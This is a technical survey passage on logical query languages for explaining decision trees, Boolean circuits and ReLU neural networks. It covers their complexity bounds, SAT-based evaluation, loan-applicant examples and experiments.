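Q-DT-FOIL allows one block of unrestricted quantifiers, all "there is" or all "for all", in front of a DT-FOIL formula. It also allows combining such formulas with "and", "or" and "not". The definition of MinimumSR above is a Q-DT-FOIL formula. To verify that (1,1,⊥,⊥) is minimum for applicant (1,1,1,1), one first checks that it is sufficient and then uses a SAT solver to look for a sufficient reason with fewer than two features. None exists, so (1,1,⊥,⊥) is minimum.

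This language can also express the 2021 stability query, despite its mixed quantifiers. One can check a given applicant by testing, for each rejecting leaf, whether a single change leads there, so only the search for an applicant needs an unrestricted quantifier.

Each block of quantifiers requires one solver call, so a fixed query needs a fixed number of calls. This puts the evaluation of Q-DT-FOIL queries in the Boolean hierarchy, the class of problems that can be solved by combining the answers to a fixed number of NP problems with "and", "or" and "not". Arenas and colleagues also prove that for every level of the hierarchy, there is a Q-DT-FOIL query that is hard for that level.

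These results are about evaluation, where the user already has a candidate explanation. Usually the user wants the computer to find one, which can be much harder for Q-DT-FOIL. The task is like finding a chess move that wins against every reply. Checking a given move takes a single search for a refutation, but finding a winning move may take a separate search for each candidate.

The proof uses a formula of this kind. Its parameter u fixes some features of a tree, and the formula is true if an accepting leaf can still be reached for every way of fixing a second set of features. Checking a given u takes one solver call. Deciding whether a suitable u exists is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, so under the usual assumptions a polynomial number of solver calls is not always enough to find one.

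### OPT-DT-FOIL: finding the best explanation

Most of the explanations that people ask for have a more manageable form: they are the best among all candidates that satisfy some condition. OPT-DT-FOIL queries have exactly this form:

min[condition, order]

The condition is a DT-FOIL formula. The order is an atomic formula that defines a strict partial order. In such an order, nothing comes before itself, and if a comes before b and b comes before c, then a comes before c. The answer is a partial instance that satisfies the condition and has no other such partial instance before it.

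To find an answer, the algorithm asks a SAT solver for any candidate that satisfies the condition. It then asks for another that satisfies the condition and comes earlier in the order, and repeats this until there is none. For applicant (1,1,1,1), let the condition be "x is a sufficient reason" and the order be ≺. The loop might run like this:

1. The solver finds (1,1,1,1), which is a sufficient reason for itself.
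2. Asked for one with fewer than four features, it finds (1,⊥,1,1).
3. Asked for one with fewer than three, it finds (1,1,⊥,⊥).
4. Asked for one with fewer than two, it finds nothing, so (1,1,⊥,⊥) is the answer.

If the order is instead strict subsumption, ⊂, the solver has to follow (1,⊥,1,1) with a sufficient reason that uses only some of its three features. There is none, so the loop stops there, at a reason that is minimal but not minimum. If the solver had found (1,1,1,⊥) in the second step, the loop would have ended at (1,1,⊥,⊥). The answer to a query can therefore depend on the solver when several explanations are equally good. A user who wants to see another explanation can add the condition that x must not contain the reason already found.

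Arenas and colleagues use a symmetry argument to show that the loop cannot go through exponentially many candidates. Suppose some order defined from ⊆ and ≼ puts (1,⊥) before (⊥,1). Swapping the two features affects neither ⊆ nor ≼, so the order must also put (⊥,1) before (1,⊥), which contradicts the definition of a strict order. In general, such an order cannot put one partial instance before another with the same numbers of 0s, 1s and ⊥s. The loop therefore never repeats a combination of these numbers, and there are at most (n + 1)³ combinations. If the order has parameters, such as the applicant from whom one measures distance, the bound is a larger polynomial. So a polynomial number of calls to an NP oracle always suffices.

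| Language | Quantifiers over partial instances | Checking an answer | Finding an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DT-FOIL | nodes and accepting leaves only | polynomial time | one solver call |
| Q-DT-FOIL | also one unrestricted block at a time | fixed number of solver calls | can be Σ₂ᵖ-hard |
| OPT-DT-FOIL | as in DT-FOIL, plus min | one solver call | polynomial number of solver calls |

Under standard assumptions, OPT-DT-FOIL can express more than DT-FOIL and less than Q-DT-FOIL.

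### What one can ask

Changing the condition or the order produces other kinds of explanation.

For the **minimum change required**, the condition is that x is a complete instance with the opposite decision, and the order prefers instances that differ from the applicant in fewer features. The relation ≼ can express this order because two instances differ in fewer features when the part on which they agree defines more features. For (1,1,1,1) the answer is (0,1,1,1), because losing the job is the only single change that leads to a rejection.

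**Maximum change allowed.** The instance x must now receive the same decision, and the order is reversed. For (1,1,1,1), the answer is (1,1,0,0), which differs in two features. For the rejected applicant (0,1,1,1), the answer is (1,0,0,0), which the tree also rejects even though all four features differ.

A **reason common to two applicants** is an x that is a sufficient reason for both. For (1,1,1,1) and (1,0,1,1), the answer is (1,⊥,1,1). For (1,0,1,1) and (1,1,0,0), there is no answer, because they share only the job, and a job alone doesn't guarantee a loan. In the talk *From Explanations to Queries*, which also uses loan applicants as its example, Arenas (2025) adds the reverse question of which explanation applies to one applicant but not the other. For an explanation that applies to (1,1,1,1) but not to (1,0,1,1), the answer is (1,1,⊥,⊥).

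**An order that ignores a feature.** A user may not want a feature such as gender to affect how the program compares explanations. The user passes in the two partial instances that define only that feature, here (⊥,⊥,0,⊥) and (⊥,⊥,1,⊥) for age, and the order compares what remains after deleting it. The answer can still include age. For (1,1,1,1), the query could return (1,1,1,⊥), because leaving out age doesn't make an explanation better under this order.

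To exclude age altogether, one has to add that requirement to the condition. The query then has no answer for (1,0,1,1), because every sufficient reason for this applicant includes age. This agrees with the earlier bias test. If age is the only protected feature, a decision is biased exactly when every sufficient reason for it includes age.

### The implementation

Arenas and colleagues wrote a Go program that translates queries into SAT problems. Unlike the 2021 prototype, it returns explanations, not just yes or no. It writes the problems in a standard format, so it can use any SAT solver that reads this format. The experiments used the solver Kissat.

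For each unknown partial instance x and each feature, the translation has three true-or-false variables indicating whether x is 0, 1 or ⊥ there. To encode AllPos, it adds one variable per node of the tree, which is true if some completion of x reaches that node. The root is always reachable. If a node is reachable and x has a 0 or 1 at the feature it tests, the child for that value is reachable. If x has a ⊥ there, both children are reachable. Every rejecting leaf must be unreachable. The solver looks for values of x that satisfy all these constraints. The number of constraints grows only in proportion to the size of the tree. The encoding of ≼ uses counters and needs on the order of n² variables and clauses.

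The speed tests used trees with 50 to 300 features and up to about 4,000 nodes. Each reported time is an average over 24 random data sets, each with its own tree, and 8 instances. On a desktop computer with 32 GB of memory, the average times for the largest trees reached roughly 3 seconds for a minimal sufficient reason, 15 seconds for a minimum one and 30 seconds for the minimum change required.

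Queries that needed more solver calls were sometimes faster. Computing a minimal sufficient reason took up to about 50 calls, since each call tends to remove a single feature, but the calls were fast. Computing a minimum sufficient reason took about 10 to 22 calls and was several times slower.

These trees were trained on random features and labels, so there was no real pattern to learn. Arenas and colleagues note that small changes easily flip the decisions of such trees, which affects how many steps the loop takes. Trees trained on real data could be faster or slower to explain.

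The group also tried the program on the MNIST digits. They turned each pixel black or white and trained trees with 500 leaves to separate one digit from all the others. For an image of a 1, the minimum sufficient reason was, as one would hope, roughly a slanted stripe of white pixels with black pixels around it. For an image of a 3, adding a single white pixel changed the classification. A determinant feature set consisted of pixels around the centre, so cropping the borders would not change any of that tree's decisions.

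An image of an 8 kept its classification when every pixel was flipped. Arenas and colleagues take this to show that the tree is somewhat insensitive to which pixels are white and which are black. One image is weak evidence for that. A branch of a 500-leaf tree usually tests only a small fraction of the pixels, and the flipped image may have reached another leaf with the same label, as (1,0,0,0) does on the loan tree. The guarantee covers only the unchanged classification, not this interpretation of it.

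The program handles every query in the paper but not every query the languages can express. The main obstacle is evaluating the atomic formulas. This takes polynomial time in theory, but the known algorithm is far too slow to use, and the group has no efficient general translation into SAT. They wrote translations by hand for the common formulas, such as ⊆, ≼ and the comparison of distances.

Users also have to write their queries into the program's source code and recompile it, instead of typing them in as they would with a database. Because the models have only two classes, users cannot ask why a model classified an image as a 3 rather than an 8. Arenas and colleagues list as next steps support for trees with more classes and numerical features, and solvers that reuse work between calls.

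## Query languages for other models: Boolean circuits and neural networks

The 2024 languages work only on decision trees because some of their quantifiers range over the nodes of a tree. In July 2026 Arenas and colleagues published ExplAIner, a language without such quantifiers. Its basic predicates are ⊆, ≼, AllPos and AllNeg. DT-FOIL defined AllPos by a formula about leaves, but ExplAIner takes it as given, so each class of models can use any algorithm that checks it. As in FOIL, two models that accept the same applicants satisfy the same formulas, regardless of their internal structure.

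### The three layers

The atomic layer consists of the atomic formulas from the 2024 paper, which use only ⊆ and ≼ and take polynomial time to evaluate.

Formulas in the quantified layer can refer to the model. They combine atomic formulas, AllPos and AllNeg with "and", "or" and "not", and may then add quantifiers. "There is" can range over all partial instances, but "for all" can range only over those that define a single feature, such as (⊥,1,⊥,⊥). With n features there are 2n of these, so an algorithm can check them one by one. Evaluating a formula in this layer is therefore in NP.

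The 2021 stability query fits into this layer even though it contains a "for all". An accepted applicant y is stable if, for every single-feature partial instance s, the model accepts some applicant who matches s and differs from y in at most one feature. If y matches s, that applicant can be y. Otherwise, it has to be y with the feature in s flipped. On the loan tree, checking all eight values of s includes checking that the model accepts each of y's four neighbours.

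The top layer joins formulas of the quantified layer with "and", "or" and "not". Negating "there is" gives an unrestricted "for all", so this layer can express that no smaller sufficient reason exists. But the syntax doesn't allow an unrestricted "for all" inside an unrestricted "there is", or the reverse. So, as with Q-DT-FOIL, a fixed query needs a fixed number of solver calls, and for every level of the Boolean hierarchy, some query is hard for that level, even on decision trees.

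### Counting positions

The atomic layer is easy to evaluate because its formulas depend only on a few counts. Take two partial instances with four features:

```
x = (1, ⊥, 0, 0)
y = (1, 1, ⊥, ⊥)
```

From left to right, the columns have the patterns (1,1), (⊥,1), (0,⊥) and (0,⊥). So (0,⊥) occurs twice, (1,1) and (⊥,1) occur once each, and the other six possible patterns don't occur. Reordering the columns affects neither ⊆ nor ≼, so these counts determine which atomic formulas hold for x and y. For example, x ⊆ y requires y to match x wherever x has a value, and the two (0,⊥) columns violate this. Similarly, x ≼ y requires y to have no more ⊥s than x, which fails because y has two and x has one.

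A quantifier adds a row. If z is a third partial instance, z puts a 0, a 1 or a ⊥ in each of the two (0,⊥) columns, so the count of two splits into three whole numbers that add up to two. "There is a partial instance z" then becomes "there are whole numbers with these sums", which replaces a search through 3ⁿ partial instances with a statement about numbers no larger than n.

Such statements, built from whole numbers with addition and comparison, belong to Presburger arithmetic. The logician Mojżesz Presburger showed that one can always rewrite them without quantifiers, though the result may include tests of whether a number is divisible by another. Take the earlier formula Cons(x,y) = ∃z (x ⊆ z ∧ y ⊆ z). A suitable z exists unless some column has a 0 in one row and a 1 in the other, so the formula reduces to an equation:

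count(0,1) + count(1,0) = 0

The equation holds here, and z = (1,1,0,0) extends both x and y. The rewriting depends only on the formula and happens once. Evaluating the formula then means counting columns and doing a little arithmetic.

The same translation yields an algorithm that decides whether an atomic formula defines a strict partial order whatever the number of features. The minimisation queries need such an order, so this algorithm can tell valid queries from invalid ones. Its worst-case running time is extremely long, but Arenas and colleagues expect the orders people use to be short and simple.

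### Which models qualify

The guarantees for the two upper layers hold for any class of models for which an algorithm can check AllPos and AllNeg in polynomial time. Decision trees meet this condition, as do several kinds of Boolean circuits and logical formulas.

The most general example in the paper is the deterministic decomposable circuit, or d-DNNF. This is a circuit of "and", "or" and "not" gates in which "not" applies only to single features. It is decomposable if the inputs of an "and" gate never share a feature, and deterministic if no applicant makes two inputs of an "or" gate true at once. The loan rule can take this form:

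x1 ∧ (x2 ∨ (¬x2 ∧ x3 ∧ x4))

The ¬x2 looks redundant, but without it applicant (1,1,1,1) would make both inputs of the "or" gate true.

These two properties make it easy to compute what fraction of the completions a circuit accepts. A feature with a known value contributes 0 or 1, and an open feature contributes ½. An "and" gate multiplies the values of its inputs, since they are independent, and an "or" gate adds them, since its inputs never overlap. For (1,⊥,⊥,⊥) this gives 1 × (½ + ½ × ½ × ½) = 5/8, matching the five accepted completions out of eight. AllPos is true when the fraction is 1, and AllNeg when it is 0. Decision trees and OBDDs both translate into such circuits without growing much. The group's earlier polynomial-time result on SHAP scores relies on the same two properties.

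A logical formula in conjunctive normal form (CNF) is a list of clauses that must all hold. AllPos is easy to check on any CNF formula, because it only requires each clause, taken separately, to hold in every completion. AllNeg is harder, because it requires that no completion satisfy all the clauses together, which is the complement of satisfiability. Two restricted forms qualify because they have fast satisfiability algorithms. In a 2-CNF formula, such as the loan rule x1 ∧ (x2 ∨ x3) ∧ (x2 ∨ x4), each clause has at most two parts. In a Horn formula, each clause has at most one variable without a "not", so it can express rules such as "if a and b, then c".

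For general CNF formulas, Arenas and colleagues keep the guarantee for queries that don't mention AllNeg. These include queries for the minimum change required and the maximum change allowed, because both concern complete instances, and a complete instance is rejected exactly when AllPos is false of it. They also include queries for sufficient reasons for accepted applicants. For formulas in disjunctive normal form (DNF), which are lists of alternatives at least one of which must hold, AllNeg is easy and AllPos is hard, the reverse of CNF, so the guarantee covers queries that don't mention AllPos.

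Perceptrons also qualify, although the paper doesn't list them, because computing a worst-case sum is enough to decide AllPos, as in the 2021 paper. ExplAIner can therefore decide whether a perceptron is biased, an NP-hard question from that 2021 paper, with a single solver call.

### Computing explanations with OPT-FOIL

As with Q-DT-FOIL, checking an answer to an ExplAIner query can still be much easier than finding one. OPT-FOIL is the language for finding answers. Its queries have the form min[condition, order], where the condition now comes from ExplAIner's quantified layer, and a polynomial number of solver calls is enough to answer them on every qualifying class of models. In the proof, the NP oracle answers only yes or no, so the algorithm builds each candidate one feature at a time. It checks whether some candidate has x1 = 0, then whether one has x1 = 1, and leaves x1 undefined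 if both answers are no. This takes at most 2n calls per candidate for n features, whereas a real SAT solver returns a whole candidate at once.

The 2026 paper also covers some kinds of explanation that the earlier papers did not. A contrastive explanation shows what would have to change for the decision to change. Formally, it is a partial instance that keeps some of the original feature values and can be completed to an instance with the opposite decision, but no longer can be if any other original value is kept. Applicant (1,1,1,1) has three: (⊥,1,1,1), (1,⊥,⊥,1) and (1,⊥,1,⊥). The first means that losing the job could be enough for a rejection. The other two mean that the applicant could also be rejected after losing the house together with either the age or the record condition. Only (⊥,1,1,1) is a maximum contrastive explanation, because it keeps the most features fixed. It corresponds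 to the minimum change required, (0,1,1,1).

A feature is necessary for a decision if every sufficient reason contains it, and relevant if at least one minimal sufficient reason does. The minimal sufficient reasons for (1,1,1,1) are (1,1,⊥,⊥) and (1,⊥,1,1). The job is therefore necessary, while the house, age and record are relevant but not necessary. The paper's printed formula for necessary features lacks a negation, so it picks out the three features that are not necessary.

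Necessity is easy to test, because a feature is necessary exactly when changing it alone reverses the decision. Relevance requires a search, and Arenas and colleagues look for any sufficient reason that stops being sufficient when the feature is deleted. If one shrinks such a reason until it is minimal, the feature has to stay, so it is relevant. For age, (1,⊥,1,1) is such a reason, since (1,⊥,⊥,1) does not guarantee a loan. This method avoids the more obvious formula, which states that there is a sufficient reason that contains the feature and has no smaller sufficient part, and so puts "for all" inside "there is".

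Leaving out the tree's nodes has a drawback. The 2024 program could search for a smallest determinant feature set, a set of features that fixes the model's decision on every input. The new paper doesn't discuss these sets. ExplAIner can define them, but the direct definition compares all pairs of instances, and the conditions in OPT-FOIL don't allow such an unrestricted "for all". The paper also presents no new program, but it suggests that a future system could save time by reusing AllPos and AllNeg checks across queries.

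### Forests and neural networks

The 2021 paper left open whether a language like FOIL could work with non-symbolic models, such as neural networks. ExplAIner's formulas are well defined for any model with binary inputs and two classes, but many popular models don't meet the condition on AllPos and AllNeg.

Checking AllNeg is coNP-hard for random forests, which consist of many decision trees and return the answer that most of them give. For the two clauses (p ∨ q ∨ r) and (¬p ∨ ¬q ∨ ¬r), one can build a forest with a small tree per clause that accepts when the clause holds, and a third tree that always rejects. The forest accepts exactly when both clauses hold, so AllNeg(⊥,⊥,⊥) is true exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable. With m clauses, one adds m − 1 trees that always reject. Swapping "accept" and "reject" shows that AllPos is also coNP-hard. Researchers have nevertheless used SAT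 solvers to explain random forests, but ExplAIner's guarantee doesn't cover such models.

Barceló and colleagues showed in 2020 that checking a sufficient reason is coNP-complete for multilayer perceptrons. AllPos and AllNeg therefore cannot both be solvable in polynomial time on these networks unless P = NP.

### Asking about inputs or about neurons

Neural networks also usually take real numbers as inputs, which FOIL and ExplAIner cannot represent. *Query languages for neural networks* (Grohe, Standke, Steegmans and Van den Bussche, 2024) studies feedforward networks with real inputs. Each hidden neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant called the bias, and applies the function ReLU(z) = max(0, z). The paper compares two query languages for these networks.

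The black-box language is first-order logic over the real numbers, with a symbol F for the function that the network computes. Its variables stand for real numbers. One of its formulas describes the smallest change that would turn a refused loan into an approved one:

F(x) > 0.9 ∧ ∀y (F(y) > 0.9 → d(x,a) ≤ d(y,a))

Here a is the refused applicant, d measures distance, and a score above 0.9 means approval. This is the real-valued counterpart of the minimum change required.

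The white-box language, FO(SUM), treats the network as a graph with numbers on it. Its variables stand for neurons, and its formulas can look up weights and biases, do arithmetic and add up values over a set of neurons, much like queries in the database language SQL. FO(SUM) can count the neurons in a layer or find connections that have no effect on the output for a given input. A black-box formula can do neither, because two networks may compute the same function with different neurons.

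FO(SUM) can answer questions about all real inputs even though it has no variables for them. For example, suppose a network with one input and two hidden neurons outputs ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), and we want to know whether any input gives an output above 0.9. The output is 0 up to x = 0, rises in a straight line to 1 at x = 1, and stays there. The slope can change only where a hidden neuron switches on, and FO(SUM) can compute these points, 0 and 1, from the weights and biases. The query then only has to check the output at those points and the slopes at the two ends. The output at x = 1 is 1, so the answer is yes.

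Grohe and colleagues prove that this works in general for networks with a fixed number of layers and inputs. On these networks, FO(SUM) can express every black-box query that uses only linear arithmetic, meaning it never multiplies two variables. With several inputs, the points become hyperplanes that cut the input space into cells. The network is linear on each cell, so the formula can range over cells instead of real numbers. FO(SUM) can also express some quantities that the black-box language cannot, such as the area under the network's curve, which is ½ between 0 and 1 in the example.

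Without a fixed number of layers, FO(SUM) cannot even compute a network's output. An FO(SUM) formula can reach only a limited distance along the network's connections, and one can replace any connection with a long chain of neurons without changing the function the network computes. Every FO(SUM) query that depends only on this function therefore has the same answer on all networks with the same numbers of inputs and outputs.

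### Recursion for deeper networks

*Recursive querying of neural networks via weighted structures* (Grohe, Standke and colleagues, 2026) removes this obstacle by adding recursion. In its language, IFP(SUM), a user can define a neuron's value in terms of the values of the neurons that feed into it. All values start undefined. The evaluation fills in the inputs first, then the neurons that depend only on them, and so on until it reaches the output, however many layers there are.

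Recursion can produce enormous numbers. If each neuron's value is the square of the previous neuron's value, starting from 2, the value after 20 steps has more than 300,000 digits. The language's scalar fragment therefore forbids multiplying two recursively defined values or dividing by such a value. Every query in this fragment runs in polynomial time. The fragment can also provably express all polynomial-time queries about the function a network computes, as long as the weights stay moderate after duplicate neurons are merged.

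However, some simple questions about deep networks are hard to answer. Grohe and colleagues show that it is NP-hard to decide whether a network with one input and one output ever produces anything other than 0. They encode an assignment to n true-or-false variables as the binary digits of a single number between 0 and 1. For example, 0.100 in binary, which is ½, stands for p = 1, q = 0, r = 0. The network extracts the digits and tests the clauses of a 3-CNF formula. Earlier proofs needed networks with many inputs.

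In the black-box language, the question is ∃x F(x) ≠ 0. So the scalar fragment cannot express every linear black-box query on deep networks unless P = NP, and the authors conjecture that full IFP(SUM) cannot either. The 2024 paper's remark that black-box queries on ReLU networks take polynomial time in principle also cannot be true for networks of unlimited depth unless P = NP.

| Language | Variables stand for | Models | Cost of a fixed query |
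|---|---|---|---|
| ExplAIner | partial instances | Boolean models with easy AllPos and AllNeg | fixed number of solver calls |
| Linear black-box logic | real numbers | ReLU networks with a fixed number of inputs | polynomial at fixed depth, otherwise can be NP-hard |
| FO(SUM) | neurons | ReLU networks, mainly of fixed depth | polynomial |
| Scalar IFP(SUM) | neurons | ReLU networks of any depth | polynomial |

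All four languages give exact answers, but the polynomial bounds for neural networks are restrictive because FO(SUM) can simulate black-box queries only when the number of inputs is constant. In a space with m dimensions, k hyperplanes can create on the order of kᵐ cells, which is too many to compute with for an image with 784 pixels. An ExplAIner formula, by contrast, works for any number of features, since each variable stands for a whole partial instance. Grohe and colleagues list a black-box language without a fixed number of inputs as an open problem, and note that "very elegant languages" for this exist over Boolean models, citing the FOIL papers of 2021 and 2024.

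Grohe (2026), in *Query Languages for Machine-Learning Models*, describes those languages as well suited to discrete models such as decision trees. He argues that most machine-learning models also have a continuous part, and that a query language should give access to it. ExplAIner came out six months later and covers more than trees, but its features are still 0 or 1.
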